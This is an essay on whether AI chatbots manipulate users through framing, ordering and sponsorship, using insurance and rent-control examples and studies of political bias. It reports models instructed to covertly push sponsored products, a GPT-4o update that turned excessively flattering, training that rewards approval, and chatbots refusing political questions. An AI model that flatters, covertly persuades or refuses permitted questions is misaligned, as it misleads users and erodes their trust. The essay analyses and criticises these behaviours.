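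These effects occur in the model, but its recommendation passes them on to the user. They are fairly easy to remove. Three plans can appear in only six orders, so the developer could run the model on all six and recommend the plan the model picks most often. That would take six times the computing, which is a lot for choosing a film but not for choosing a year's health insurance. A developer who knows about the bias and skips this step can't excuse it on the grounds that the model had to read the plans in some order.

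### What sponsored advice does to people

A chatbot's operator, the company that offers it to the public, might want Rosa to take Cedar because Cedar's insurer pays for each new customer. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how much difference such an interest could make. In the study, 2,012 people in the United States who read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly made a fifth of the books "sponsored", so anyone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models.

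The last column shows the average detection score across everyone. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, and those who noticed no promotion scored zero.

| What the participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
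| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The second and third rows separate what a chatbot can't avoid from what it can. Some book had to come first, and being first in the chat raised the sponsored share by about 7 points over blind choice. With instructions to persuade, which the operator could have left out, the rise was 41 points. So position alone produced about a sixth of the effect, and the operator could have spread that advantage across the books by shuffling them.

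The models did this partly by making the other books less appealing, adding caveats or describing them flatly. Conversations with more of this were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, but the researchers didn't assign these techniques at random, so they can't be sure which ones influenced people's choices. In Rosa's case, the chatbot could promote Cedar without praising it much. It might mention that some people find Alder's bills a shock, and describe Birch in one dull sentence.

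The sponsored share was 5.7 points lower with the warning and the labels, a difference that could have been due to chance. This resembles the experiments in which defaults kept their influence after people had learned about them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed a book was sponsored but didn't treat the chatbot's arguments as advertising. The researchers would consider stronger remedies, such as separating recommendations from commercial aims and having outsiders audit operators' instructions to the chatbot.

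Afterwards, participants could swap their book for a dollar. People the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, and when they learned about the promotion, the share who kept them fell by only about 5 percentage points. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, and it may be. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, so on average they suited people no better than the others. People's contentment with a book they haven't read is also weak evidence about how they would feel about an insurance plan, because its faults might not appear until they are in hospital.

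Companies have good reason to want to appear in such answers. In *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), people with no recent observed interest in a brand searched for it, or visited its website or a retailer's page for it, after an assistant named it. The study was observational, so something else may have prompted both the conversation and the visit. It also didn't record sales. But Koralus notes that agencies already sell services for getting products into ChatGPT's answers. An operator that takes no money may therefore still pass on someone else's marketing.

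### The same fact in different words

The wording of a recommendation can matter when nobody is selling anything. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) had 529 people choose an instant coffee or a hotel from recommendations that matched their stated preferences. Half the options had greener packaging or an environmental certificate. A language model wrote a short explanation for each recommendation, and the researchers varied what it wrote about the environment.

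| What the explanation said | Chose a greener option |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the environment | 51% |
| The packaging or certificate, stated plainly | 54% |
| What the packaging or certificate achieves | 69% |
| That many other customers had chosen it for this reason | 67% |

For both coffee and hotels, the plain statement made no clear difference, but the other two did. People who read about the benefits also found the choice easier, and all the groups were equally satisfied with what they chose.

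Halimeh and colleagues describe this as presenting the same verified fact in different ways, but their examples add to the fact. One plain explanation recommended a hotel for its Green Key certificate. Its counterpart added that the certificate means the hotel is "helping preserve the planet for generations to come". Because this is a further claim, the 15 extra points aren't purely a framing effect. The sentence about other customers goes even further beyond the verified fact. The researchers checked that the greener options had the packaging or certificate, but this couldn't show whether many customers had chosen them for that reason.

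Plain wording isn't always best either. Someone who has never heard of Green Key would learn more from a sentence about what it requires, and Rosa would learn more from "you could pay $6,000 for treatment before Alder pays anything" than from "Alder has a $6,000 deductible". The chatbot can explain what a fact means for her without telling her that thousands of people like her chose Cedar.

### Predicting one person

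Carolyn meets the prediction condition only for groups. Ivanković and Moles say she would need to know the disgruntled customer's tastes and values intimately to predict what he will eat.

A technology company can know much more about groups than Carolyn does. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week experiment, with eight groups of about a million people each, in which Netflix showed certain kinds of programme more often to some users than to others. A chatbot's developer could likewise compare answers that begin with a recommendation to answers that end with one. If the chatbot remembers past conversations, it may also be able to predict what Rosa will do. Over several months, she may have told it that she dreads debt, that her mother is ill, and that late in the evening she agrees to whatever will let her go to bed.

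Even so, the developer may not meet the condition, because it covers every available arrangement and an answer to Rosa could take countless forms, far more than the handful of layouts a counter has. A developer who has tested twenty answers is like Bridget, who understands several layouts but not all, so the complaint about method would still apply. For a narrower decision, such as which of three plans to name first, the developer has few options and could meet the condition as easily as the prison warden with two tins of paint.

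Suppose she does meet it. On Ivanković and Moles's view, she is then responsible only for what her chatbot promotes, but better prediction makes that responsibility much more demanding. An employer with a single pension default can say that one savings rate has to serve both a young parent and a 55-year-old. A manager who displays the iron-enriched dish doesn't know which customer it could harm. The developer of a chatbot that adapts to each user has neither excuse. If Rosa has told the chatbot that she can't spare more than $300 a month, its developer can't defend a push towards Cedar by saying that Cedar suits most people.

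The developer also has this knowledge because she chose to test wordings on users and store what they said. If full knowledge cleared her of the complaint about method, a company could excuse itself by collecting more of Rosa's secrets, while a rival that had kept less would still be open to the complaint. It was already odd that Bill could clear himself by taking more classes, and it is worse when the knowledge comes from the person complaining.

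Better prediction also makes more influence avoidable. A system that can tell that Rosa agrees to anything late at night can suggest that she decide in the morning, which Carolyn could not do for each of her forty students. The developer may still be unable to avoid some influence, but as prediction improves, she can call less of it inevitable.

Ivanković and Moles mention in a footnote that AI might eliminate the role of choice architect in the distant future. Nobody wrote Rosa's answer, but people decided what to train the model for and what to instruct it to do, and that may be enough to make them choice architects.

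### Whose intention?

Several of the accounts that distinguished the four clerks depend on what the clerk intended. Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* begins with Iago, who tricks Othello into believing that his wife is unfaithful. Once the plot comes out, everyone knows who manipulated Othello and whom to be angry with. Jongepier and Klenk point out that online it is often unclear who has manipulated us, or whether the question even makes sense. If the chatbot steers Rosa towards Cedar, we can look for an intention in three places.

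The operator's instructions are the simplest case. If the operator told the model to promote Cedar, the operator is like a manager who gives the clerks a script. In the e-book experiments, the researchers who wrote the instructions intended to sell particular books, while the companies that had built the five models had no view about which book anyone should read.

The training objective is less straightforward. Developers adjust a model to produce more of what scores well, and the score may depend on whether people approve of an answer or how long they keep using the product. A developer who rewards approval intends to please users, but she need not intend Rosa to take Cedar, or know that Cedar exists. Krook worries about chatbots whose aims differ from those of their users, as when someone wants emotional support from a system that serves to maximise a company's profits. Their aims can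 differ even if nobody at the company wants to hurt anyone.

The last place to look is the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. It might include a plan to mention the $7,800 first so that Rosa rules out Alder. A person with that plan would have the kind of intention Dr Ames had when she chose a survival rate to get a signature. But philosophers disagree about whether a model can intend anything. The written plan also may not be what produced the answer, so an innocent-looking plan would prove little too.

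A more practical approach is to test whether the chatbot's recommendation depends on the sponsor. An auditor can run Rosa's conversation a thousand times with Cedar as the sponsor and a thousand times with Alder, whereas Mr Hale couldn't make his surgeon repeat the consultation with a different treatment in mind. If the recommendation changes with the sponsor, the auditor has learned about the chatbot what Mr Hale wanted to know about Dr Ames, without having to decide whether a model has a mind. Salvi and colleagues did something similar when they chose the sponsored books at random, so that only the sponsorship could explain why people picked them so often. However, an outsider would need the operator's cooperation to change the sponsor, and Salvi and colleagues warn that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives and logs.

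### A wording that nobody chose

Training can favour a frame because of its effect on people, even if no one decides to use that frame. Suppose a model early in training describes plans like Cedar as "the plan that lets you stop worrying" in 10 per cent of its answers and as "the plan with the highest premiums" in the other 90 per cent. Users approve of 60 per cent of the reassuring answers and 50 per cent of the plain ones. Suppose also each round of training multiplies the odds of the reassuring wording by 60/50, or 1.2.

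The odds start at 1 to 9. After 12 rounds they are 1.2¹² to 9, or almost exactly even. After 24 rounds they are nearly 9 to 1, so the model uses the reassuring wording in about 90 per cent of its answers. Real training is much messier, but the example requires only some variation in wording and a reward for the wording that people like. No one at the company has to propose the phrase or even read it.

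The skeleton staff in Carolyn's old cafeteria also produced a layout that nobody planned. But they would have put the food in the same places however that affected students, whereas the reassuring phrase is common only because of how it affects users. "Nobody chose it" is therefore a weaker defence for the chatbot than for the cafeteria.

On Wilkinson's account, this is manipulation only if the model itself intends to control Rosa. Noggle's trickery account gives the same result, because nobody is trying to make Rosa mistake comfort for value, though the phrase may work by causing that mistake. On the hidden influence account, the phrase is manipulative if a company can impose an influence without meaning to. Klenk's account fits best, since the developer rewarded approval without making sure the answers revealed good reasons. But Klenk would have to accept that wanting Rosa's approval is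 enough, since the developer doesn't mind which plan she takes.

Two chapters in Jongepier and Klenk's edited book suggest other ways to treat such cases. Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt discuss systems that maximise how much people use them. They regard the resulting manipulation as emergent, and closer to collective action than to anything one person intends. Jessica Pepp and three co-authors suggest that we might speak as if machines could manipulate us, even if they don't literally do so, and ask what purpose the concept of manipulation should serve.

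Speaking this way would let Rosa describe what happened to her, but she also needs someone to complain to, most obviously the developer. Before the developer knows about the phrase, she is at fault in the same way as the roofer who throws tiles without looking. If she learns that the phrase leads people to overpay and keeps it because they like it, she is like the shopkeeper who leaves the misleading sign in his window, and her intentions are fairly clear.

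The developer can check for manipulation before anyone complains by adapting a test from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Participants read about two invented food supplements, one more effective and the other less risky, and rate their preference on a scale from 0 to 100. They then learn more, in some cases by talking to a model. She could do the same with Alder and Cedar to see whether the conversation shifts people's preferences more than the facts alone would. She can't learn this from approval ratings, because a user who is overpaying for Cedar but happy with it will approve of the answer.

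### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein sees AI as a way to improve nudges. According to Koralus, Sunstein's 2024 article *Choice Engines and Paternalistic AI* suggests that personalisation could solve a problem with nudges that treat everyone alike. Warning labels on sugary drinks, for example, are meant to help people who struggle with self-control, but have little effect on them. The labels have more effect on people who don't struggle with it, and those people dislike them. An AI system that could distinguish the two groups could warn only the people who would benefit. Sunstein adds that we would have to watch for illegitimate aims, manipulation and biases in the AI itself.

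The case for personalising is strong where people's needs differ, as they do with insurance. Personalising would also reduce the problem with the electricity clerks, where an order that corrected the average could still leave more callers with the wrong tariff. A good choice engine would recommend Birch to Rosa and Alder to her healthy, cash-strapped neighbour. But it would help only the people who used it, and Bundorf and her co-authors found that the people they expected to respond most to an algorithm's advice were less likely to ask for it.

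Koralus replies by asking whose agent the system is. A health agency may show him a gruesome warning when he buys tobacco, but he doubts that anybody would buy a private assistant that did this unless it was the only kind allowed. He concludes that personalised versions of many existing nudges make sense only if a central body has considerable control over the AI. That conclusion is too quick, because the man who has his partner lock up his sweets might well pay for a strict assistant, and he could cancel it. But Koralus is right that the same warning means something different when the person who sees it didn't ask for it.

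His objection about accountability is better. Everyone in Carolyn's queue sees the same fruit in the same place, so customers can discuss it and organise a protest. If a chatbot gives Rosa one nudge and her neighbour another, neither can tell what the other was told, and they have no common policy to argue about. In the extreme case, Koralus says, all they would share is a general notice that their AI may contain nudges in the public interest, which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Sunstein himself says officials owe citizens transparency, so this objection is based on his own standard.

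Audits could restore some of what personalisation takes away. An auditor can send a chatbot questions from thousands of invented customers and compare the answers. But invented customers don't have months of past conversation, as Rosa does, so audits work least well where personalisation is deepest. The public would also have to rely on auditors to tell them what they could once see for themselves.

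Koralus also worries about how many decisions such a system could affect. A pension default affects one choice, but people might consult an assistant about nearly everything. People partly discover what they value by making decisions, and if the assistant also supplies the criteria for those decisions, it may influence whether they keep relying on it. Another of his worries is that people would learn less from experience. An assistant with a fixed picture of the insurance market would tend to hide the options it ruled out on that basis, and when the market changed, fewer people would have looked at the alternatives.

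### Do questions steer too?

Koralus would rather have assistants that behave like good philosophy tutors. A good tutor makes sure that students have faced the main questions, without trying to win them over to her own view. He calls the aim erotetic equilibrium, from the Greek for questioning. A person's judgement is in equilibrium if taking up any question in an appropriate range wouldn't change it. The person doesn't have to go through every question, and Koralus accepts that unlimited questioning would leave people unable to decide anything.

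The assistant might ask Rosa whether she wants to keep her doctor, whether she could find $6,000 if she fell ill, and how she would feel about paying for Cedar in a year when she stayed well. If she leans towards Alder and the second question changes her mind, the new view is hers, because she would have reached it if she had thought of the question herself. Koralus wants users to own and control such assistants, keep what they say private, and choose among competing ones. That would remove the operator who earns money from Cedar, although an assistant that learns from its owner's approval could still learn to use the reassuring phrase.

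But questions can also frame a choice. If the assistant first asks "How much can you afford each month?", Rosa will think about premiums, and Alder will look good. If it first asks "What would happen if you needed an operation?", she will think about hospital bills, and Cedar will look good. Three questions, like three plans, can come in six orders, and any list of questions leaves others out.

Koralus knows this, and one of his own examples is a food delivery app that asks a hungry customer, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" The customer would have ordered fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby, and would have stood by that choice on reflection. The question makes the customer afraid of missing out, so he orders something else. Koralus also grants that a tutor's own opinions affect which questions she raises. He thinks questioning is acceptable when the questioner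 is trying to help the other person reach equilibrium, and he says an assistant would need to be a truth-seeking agent to do this.

That makes the proposal depend on the assistant's aims, which are hard to establish for a trained system. His idea of equilibrium suggests a test that doesn't depend on them. Chwang held that consent is free of a framing effect if the patient would still have consented under any other wording. The assistant could check Rosa's choice in a similar way by asking about monthly costs first, letting her choose, and then bringing up the operation to see whether she still wants the same plan.

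Another advantage of a question over a nudge is that it usually works through an answer Rosa gives herself. If the assistant recommends Birch because she said she wanted to keep her doctor, she can see that her answer led to the recommendation and change it, but she can't undo the effect of having read Cedar first. This doesn't protect her from a loaded question such as "Would you really risk your health to save $250 a month?", but she is more likely to notice that than to notice that Birch got only one dull sentence.

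Going through the questions might take Rosa ten minutes, which is reasonable for a year's insurance but would be too long for choosing a sandwich. She may also be tired and just want an answer. She asked which plan to take, and an assistant that replies only with questions ignores that request. It could tell her that Birch looks best if she wants to keep her doctor, and that Alder would save her $1,200 in a healthy year if she doesn't mind changing doctors. This gives her a recommendation, in effect asks whether she wants to keep her doctor, and shows her that her answer would change the advice.

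## A chatbot asked a contested political question

Rosa could check a recommendation of Birch against her own budget and her wish to keep her doctor. Answers to political questions are harder to check. Suppose Omar will vote next month on whether his city should adopt rent control, a legal limit on what landlords may charge. He asks a chatbot whether rent control helps tenants. The chatbot's developer can say, as the surgeon could, that the answer has to be worded somehow, and can add that no wording is neutral on a question like this.

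Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) claim in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that AI cannot avoid favouring some political viewpoints over others.

### Why neutrality may be impossible

Some of their reasons come from political philosophy. Neutrality favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, held by moderates. Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger. No one could confirm that an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know the intentions behind it.

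Other reasons are technical. Models learn from text people wrote and from the judgements of people who rate answers, and either group may lean one way. A model's answers also vary between runs, so a model that was neutral on average could still give Omar a slanted answer.

Some of these points don't count against a neutral answer to Omar. Both campaigns in his city can accept tolerance and civility, so an answer that assumes those values favours neither. The point about moderates shows that a centrist answer isn't neutral, but a chatbot can report what happened to rents elsewhere without proposing a moderate amount of rent control. If nobody can verify a developer's intentions, neutrality is hard to prove but could still be achieved. The technical reasons are more troubling, because they apply even to a developer who is trying to be fair.

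Fisher and colleagues grant that one kind of neutrality, which philosophers call neutrality of justification, may be possible. It requires that the reasons for a political principle not assume that one view of the good life is better than others. A developer could likewise have an impartial reason for choosing an answer that happens to help one side.

They also draw a different lesson from the impossibility of complete neutrality than defenders of nudging usually do. Quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz, they say that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and they conclude that developers should get as close to it as they can. A developer who accepts their argument can't use it to excuse whatever answer her chatbot gives.

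### Two accurate answers about rent control

To see how much of an answer's slant a developer could avoid, imagine that another city with 1,000 rented flats adopted rent control five years ago. Researchers agree on four results. Landlords sold 100 of the flats to people who live in them. The 900 households that still rent pay $100 a month less than they would have done. Fewer of those households have had to move. Newcomers now need seven weeks to find a flat instead of four. (The figures are invented, and real studies of rent control seldom leave so little to argue about.)

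The chatbot could tell Omar: "Rent protection has helped most tenants. It saves 900 households $100 a month, and fewer of them have had to leave their homes. The number of rented flats has fallen by 100."

Or it could tell him: "Price controls have shrunk the rental market. Landlords have sold 100 of the city's 1,000 rented flats, and newcomers search for seven weeks instead of four. The 900 households that still rent pay $100 a month less."

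| | "Rent protection" answer | "Price controls" answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opens with | The benefit to most tenants | The loss of rented flats |
| Fact found only here | Fewer households have had to move | Newcomers search for longer |
| The lost flats | "fallen by 100" | "100 of the city's 1,000" |
| Last thing Omar reads | The loss of flats | The saving in rent |

Every sentence in both answers is true in the imagined city, but a reader of the first would probably expect rent control to help, while a reader of the second would probably have doubts.

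The developer can remove most of these differences. The chatbot can use the ballot paper's name for the policy and include all four facts in about fifty words. It still has to put one fact first, but the developer can vary the order between users, much as California rotates the order of candidates on its ballots. This would be fair to the two campaigns, though Omar would still read only one version.

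The meaning of "tenants" is harder. If it means people who rent a flat now, the policy helped most of them. If it includes people looking for a flat to rent, the policy helped some and hurt others. The chatbot can say: "It helped people who already had a flat and made it harder for others to find one." This is better than either of the original answers, but it leaves out repairs, new building and landlords' incomes. Any of these might matter to a voter, and no answer can include everything. As with the points of comparison between Rosa's insurance plans, someone or something has to select what to include. The developer can fairly call only the influence of that selection unavoidable, and it is much smaller than the difference between the two original answers.

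### Eight ways to get closer

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a model's behaviour across many answers, and one to the whole range of AI systems that people can use. They would apply to Omar's question roughly as follows.

| Technique | What Omar would get | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal | No answer | He learns nothing |
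| Avoidance | A related fact, such as when cities first adopted rent control | It may not help him, and some facts sound like endorsements |
| Reasonable pluralism | All the reasonable views | Someone has to decide which views are reasonable |
| Output transparency | An answer with a label describing its slant | The slant can still influence him |
| Uniform neutrality | The answer that everyone else gets | It ignores his circumstances |
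| Reflective neutrality | An answer that leans the way he does | It may entrench his views |
| System transparency | A published account of the model's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | A choice of chatbots that lean different ways | He may be confused, or use only one |

Some of the techniques conflict. Uniform neutrality would give Omar and his landlord the same answer, while reflective neutrality would give each of them an answer he already agreed with, so a developer who moves closer to one moves away from the other. She can't follow an instruction to be "as neutral as possible" until she decides which kind of neutrality Omar is entitled to. Reflective neutrality seems wrong for a referendum, because a tenant and a landlord who are both told they were right learn nothing about rent control.

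Reasonable pluralism suits Omar's question best, but it can mislead where the evidence is one-sided. Fisher and colleagues warn of "both-sidesism", which treats less credible views as equally valid. They also tested four models on questions they thought called for a straight answer, about rights in the UN's Declaration of Human Rights. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave several viewpoints 68.8 per cent of the time. Someone who asks whether people have a right not to be enslaved, and gets a survey of opinion, may think the matter is more open than it is.

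On 150 contested political questions, each asked in 20 ways, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered several viewpoints in 99.3 per cent of its answers. Llama 3.3, from Meta, took a side without saying so in 8.1 per cent, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did so in 20.8 per cent. However, GPT-4o also labelled the answers, including its own. When two people checked a sample of the labels, agreement was 75 per cent.

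### Do slanted answers change people's opinions?

Fisher and colleagues cite several experiments in which politically biased models influenced people's opinions and decisions. If the wording had no effect on anyone's opinion, Omar's developer would have little to answer for. Fisher and colleagues also report that models can influence political decisions even when people know about the bias, so they don't think labeling it solves the problem. Defaults similarly continued to influence people's choices after disclosure.

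*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models differ significantly in the ideological framing of their answers to everyday political questions, and that talking to them influences political attitudes. The second finding comes from a US survey experiment that compared the same participants' responses under different conditions. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

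They had to predict which way each conversation would push people, and a model's general leaning was a poor guide. For example, a model could be liberal overall but conservative on climate change. Anyone who expected it to make people more liberal on climate change might find no effect or the opposite effect, and wrongly conclude that the model had no influence.

Averaging across topics can also hide a model's bias, just as the electricity company's totals hid the callers with the wrong tariff. If a model leans left on rent and equally far right on taxes, its average is neutral, but it still steers Omar on the referendum and again when he asks about his tax bill.

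These experiments don't show how much slanted answers matter in real elections. A person whose opinion shifts in a survey may shift back before polling day, and Omar will also hear from neighbours, newspapers and both campaigns. But a referendum can be decided by a few hundred votes, and a popular chatbot may answer the same question for thousands of voters.

### The rules that developers set

OpenAI publishes its rules for how its models should behave in the *Model Spec*. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which accompanied a new version in early 2025, lists avoiding "steering users with an agenda" among the aims. The October 2025 version adds that OpenAI will not allow people to use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to erode participation in civic life.

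*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes objectivity as a default, so Omar can get the best case against rent control if he explicitly asks for it. A hint about his politics should not be enough to change the facts he gets. OpenAI also promises that in its own products, such as ChatGPT, it will never intentionally compromise objectivity through system messages, the instructions it adds to a conversation. It says it aims to optimise answers for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user.

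In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says Claude should not volunteer political opinions, should prefer neutral terms to loaded ones where possible, and should be able to describe each side's view in a way that side would recognise and support. Anthropic puts such instructions in Claude's system prompt, and in training it rewards answers that fit a list of traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal.

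That last trait is a strange guide for answering a question like Omar's. If the evidence on some policy strongly supported what conservatives say about it, an accurate answer might sound conservative, and training would then reward a more evasive answer. Anthropic also asks for factual accuracy, so it presumably doesn't want this, but the two aims can conflict.

Neither company's rules cover every chatbot built on its models. Businesses that build on Claude can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. OpenAI encourages such businesses to follow its transparency commitments but doesn't require them to. If Omar uses an app made by the landlords' association, he may get an answer that the association has designed to win his vote.

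The rules also describe intentions, and training can produce behavior that doesn't match them. OpenAI calls the Model Spec a target and says that its models don't yet fully reflect it. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged this. OpenAI said that an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed. The reassuring phrase in the example about Rosa's insurance spread in a similar way.

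### How the companies measure their own bias

For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. OpenAI looked for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
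- covering one side of an issue that has several
- refusing to discuss politics without a valid reason

Another model, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 to 1, where higher meant more biased. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107, and its GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions produced little bias and charged ones a moderate amount, with charged liberal questions producing more than charged conservative ones.

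OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledges, most people ask about other things, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 concerned politics, 0.01 per cent of all responses would be 2 per cent of the political ones.

Anthropic tested models for political even-handedness with pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending the Democrats' health policy and one for an essay defending the Republicans'. A model does badly if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97 per cent, Grok 4 in 96 per cent, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94 per cent. GPT-5 scored 89 per cent and Llama 4 66 per cent.

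Anthropic's own models didn't come first, which counts in its favour. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. Claude also ran with a system prompt asking it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without one. Anthropic says system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so the five-point gap between Sonnet and GPT-5 could partly reflect the set-up.

Anthropic checked the grading with other models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet about even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 per cent of the time. The models therefore grade consistently, but they could miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

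Most of Anthropic's pairs also don't test for the problem Omar raises. When a user asks for an essay in favour of rent control, the user has chosen the side, and Anthropic checks whether the model serves both sides equally well. A model could write two equally good essays and still answer "Does rent control help tenants?" with the paragraph about price controls. OpenAI's test is better on this point because it includes neutral questions and penalises one-sided coverage.

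Researchers outside the companies have found a clearer lean. *Large Means Left* (2025), which compared models' positions with German politics, found a left-leaning bias that grew with model size and varied with the language of the statements. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models in 14 languages with the Political Compass, a questionnaire that maps people's political opinions. The researchers phrased each statement in 11 ways to check that the results didn't depend on the wording. Larger models again shifted to the left, and also towards libertarian positions.

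OpenAI objects that tests like the Political Compass often rely on multiple-choice questions, which cover little of what people actually ask. The criticism is fair, because a model forced to agree or disagree with a statement about rent may show a lean that never appears when it can write three balanced paragraphs. But the lean might also affect which of the four facts about the imagined city the model mentions first, and neither a questionnaire nor a pair of essays would detect that. A more direct test would measure people's opinions before and after they read a model's answers to plain questions, as the developer of Rosa's chatbot could do with Alder and Cedar.

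### What the US government requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It set two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, for language models that federal agencies buy. According to GovExec (2025), the models must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas".

The White House's Office of Management and Budget turned the order into procurement rules that December. Its *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the principles to their procurement policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate them. Lawfare explains that sellers must at least provide documents such as usage policies and model descriptions. For some uses, agencies may also ask for system prompts and bias evaluations. National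 security systems are exempt. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* adds that agencies should write contracts they can terminate if a seller refuses to correct a violation.

The rules expire on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise. Agencies have been applying them, and in May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made them mandatory across its own purchasing, including for the agency that looks after nuclear weapons.

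They don't apply to the chatbot on Omar's phone, although a company might prefer to sell everyone the same model. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's publication of its bias measure in the context of the administration's campaign against "woke AI".

The documents that agencies can demand would help anyone investigating why a model frames an issue as it does. The harder problem is who decides what counts as a dogma. A government has its own position on many contested questions, and the title of this order mentions only one side's errors. If a company reworded its answers about immigration to stop an official's complaints, it might remove a slant or add one, and the official's satisfaction wouldn't show which.

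### Three standards for an unavoidable frame

After cutting what she can, a developer still has to choose some frame for the rest. She could judge the frame by acceptance (whether both sides would regard it as fair), disclosure (whether she could tell users why she chose it), or selection (whether she chose it for the opinion it produces).

The developer can easily test acceptance by showing the draft answer to 100 supporters and 100 opponents of rent control and asking them to mark anything unfair. Supporters would object to "price controls" and opponents to "rent protection", and each side would notice if its best argument was missing. But both sides can be content with an answer that leaves somebody out, such as people who hope to move to the city. Those people can't vote in its referendum, so neither campaign has much reason to mention them. Either side could also reject an accurate figure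 because it is embarrassing. The developer should therefore ask both groups about the presentation and leave the facts to people who can check them.

Disclosure screens out reasons that work only while hidden. No developer would want to print "We put the savings first because more people then voted yes" under the answer, just as Max wouldn't want to tell Mrs Lind about his commission. But disclosure doesn't stop a sincere partisan, who may happily explain that she wrote "rent protection" because tenants need protecting. It also helps little with wording that emerged from training, which may have no reason behind it to disclose. And publishing a reason, like adding a label, may not remove the slant.

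Selection gets closest to what Dr Ames did wrong, which was to choose a survival rate because it got signatures. To apply it, we can ask whether the developer would keep the frame if she learned that it moved voters the other way. If she chose it because people understood it best, she would. Under this standard, she may measure how each wording affects opinions, since she needs to know that to find a slant, but she may not use the results to win votes for one side.

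This standard misses slants that nobody selected. A model may write "price controls" because the phrase was common in its training data, and Omar is no better informed when the slant is accidental. The standard is harder to apply when a model is rewarded for approval. If supporters of rent control approve of answers that favour it and opponents approve of answers against it, training may teach the model to tell each user what he already thinks. The developer has then selected for agreement, though not for any one opinion, and users on both sides may become harder to persuade.

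| Answer | Would both sides accept it? | Could the developer disclose her reason? | Was it chosen without regard to the opinion it produces? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair wording, in an order chosen because it wins "yes" votes | Probably | No | No |
| "Price controls", picked up from training data | No | She has no reason to disclose | Yes |
| An answer that leaves out newcomers for brevity | Probably | Yes | Yes |
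| An openly pro-tenant chatbot that Omar chose | No | Yes | No |

The answer that leaves out newcomers passes all three standards but is still poor, so the standards can't replace knowledge of the subject. The pro-tenant chatbot fails two, yet it hardly seems manipulative if Omar chose it for its views, just as he might buy a newspaper for its editorials. The order chosen to win votes is the clearest case of manipulation in the table, though people who read only the answer would probably approve of it. A developer who wants to be fair to both campaigns should rely mainly on acceptance. If the complaint is that she manipulated Omar, her reason for choosing the frame matters more, and outsiders may need her test records to discover it.

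### Refusing to answer

She could avoid choosing a frame by having the chatbot decline political questions. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal well for safety, clarity and fairness, but poorly for usefulness and user control. OpenAI, by contrast, counts an unjustified political refusal as a form of bias, and Anthropic measures refusals for the same reason. In Anthropic's test, Llama 4 refused 9 per cent of requests, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5 per cent, and Grok 4 refused almost none.

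A chatbot's refusal to answer can affect a vote even if its wording is neutral. Suppose 1,000 undecided voters ask about rent control, and 500 would vote for it after reading a balanced answer. If the chatbot declines, they rely on leaflets instead. The landlords' association has printed more of these than the tenants' union, so only 430 vote in favour, 70 fewer than if the chatbot had given a balanced answer. This is what Fisher and colleagues mean when they say that inaction favours the stronger side.

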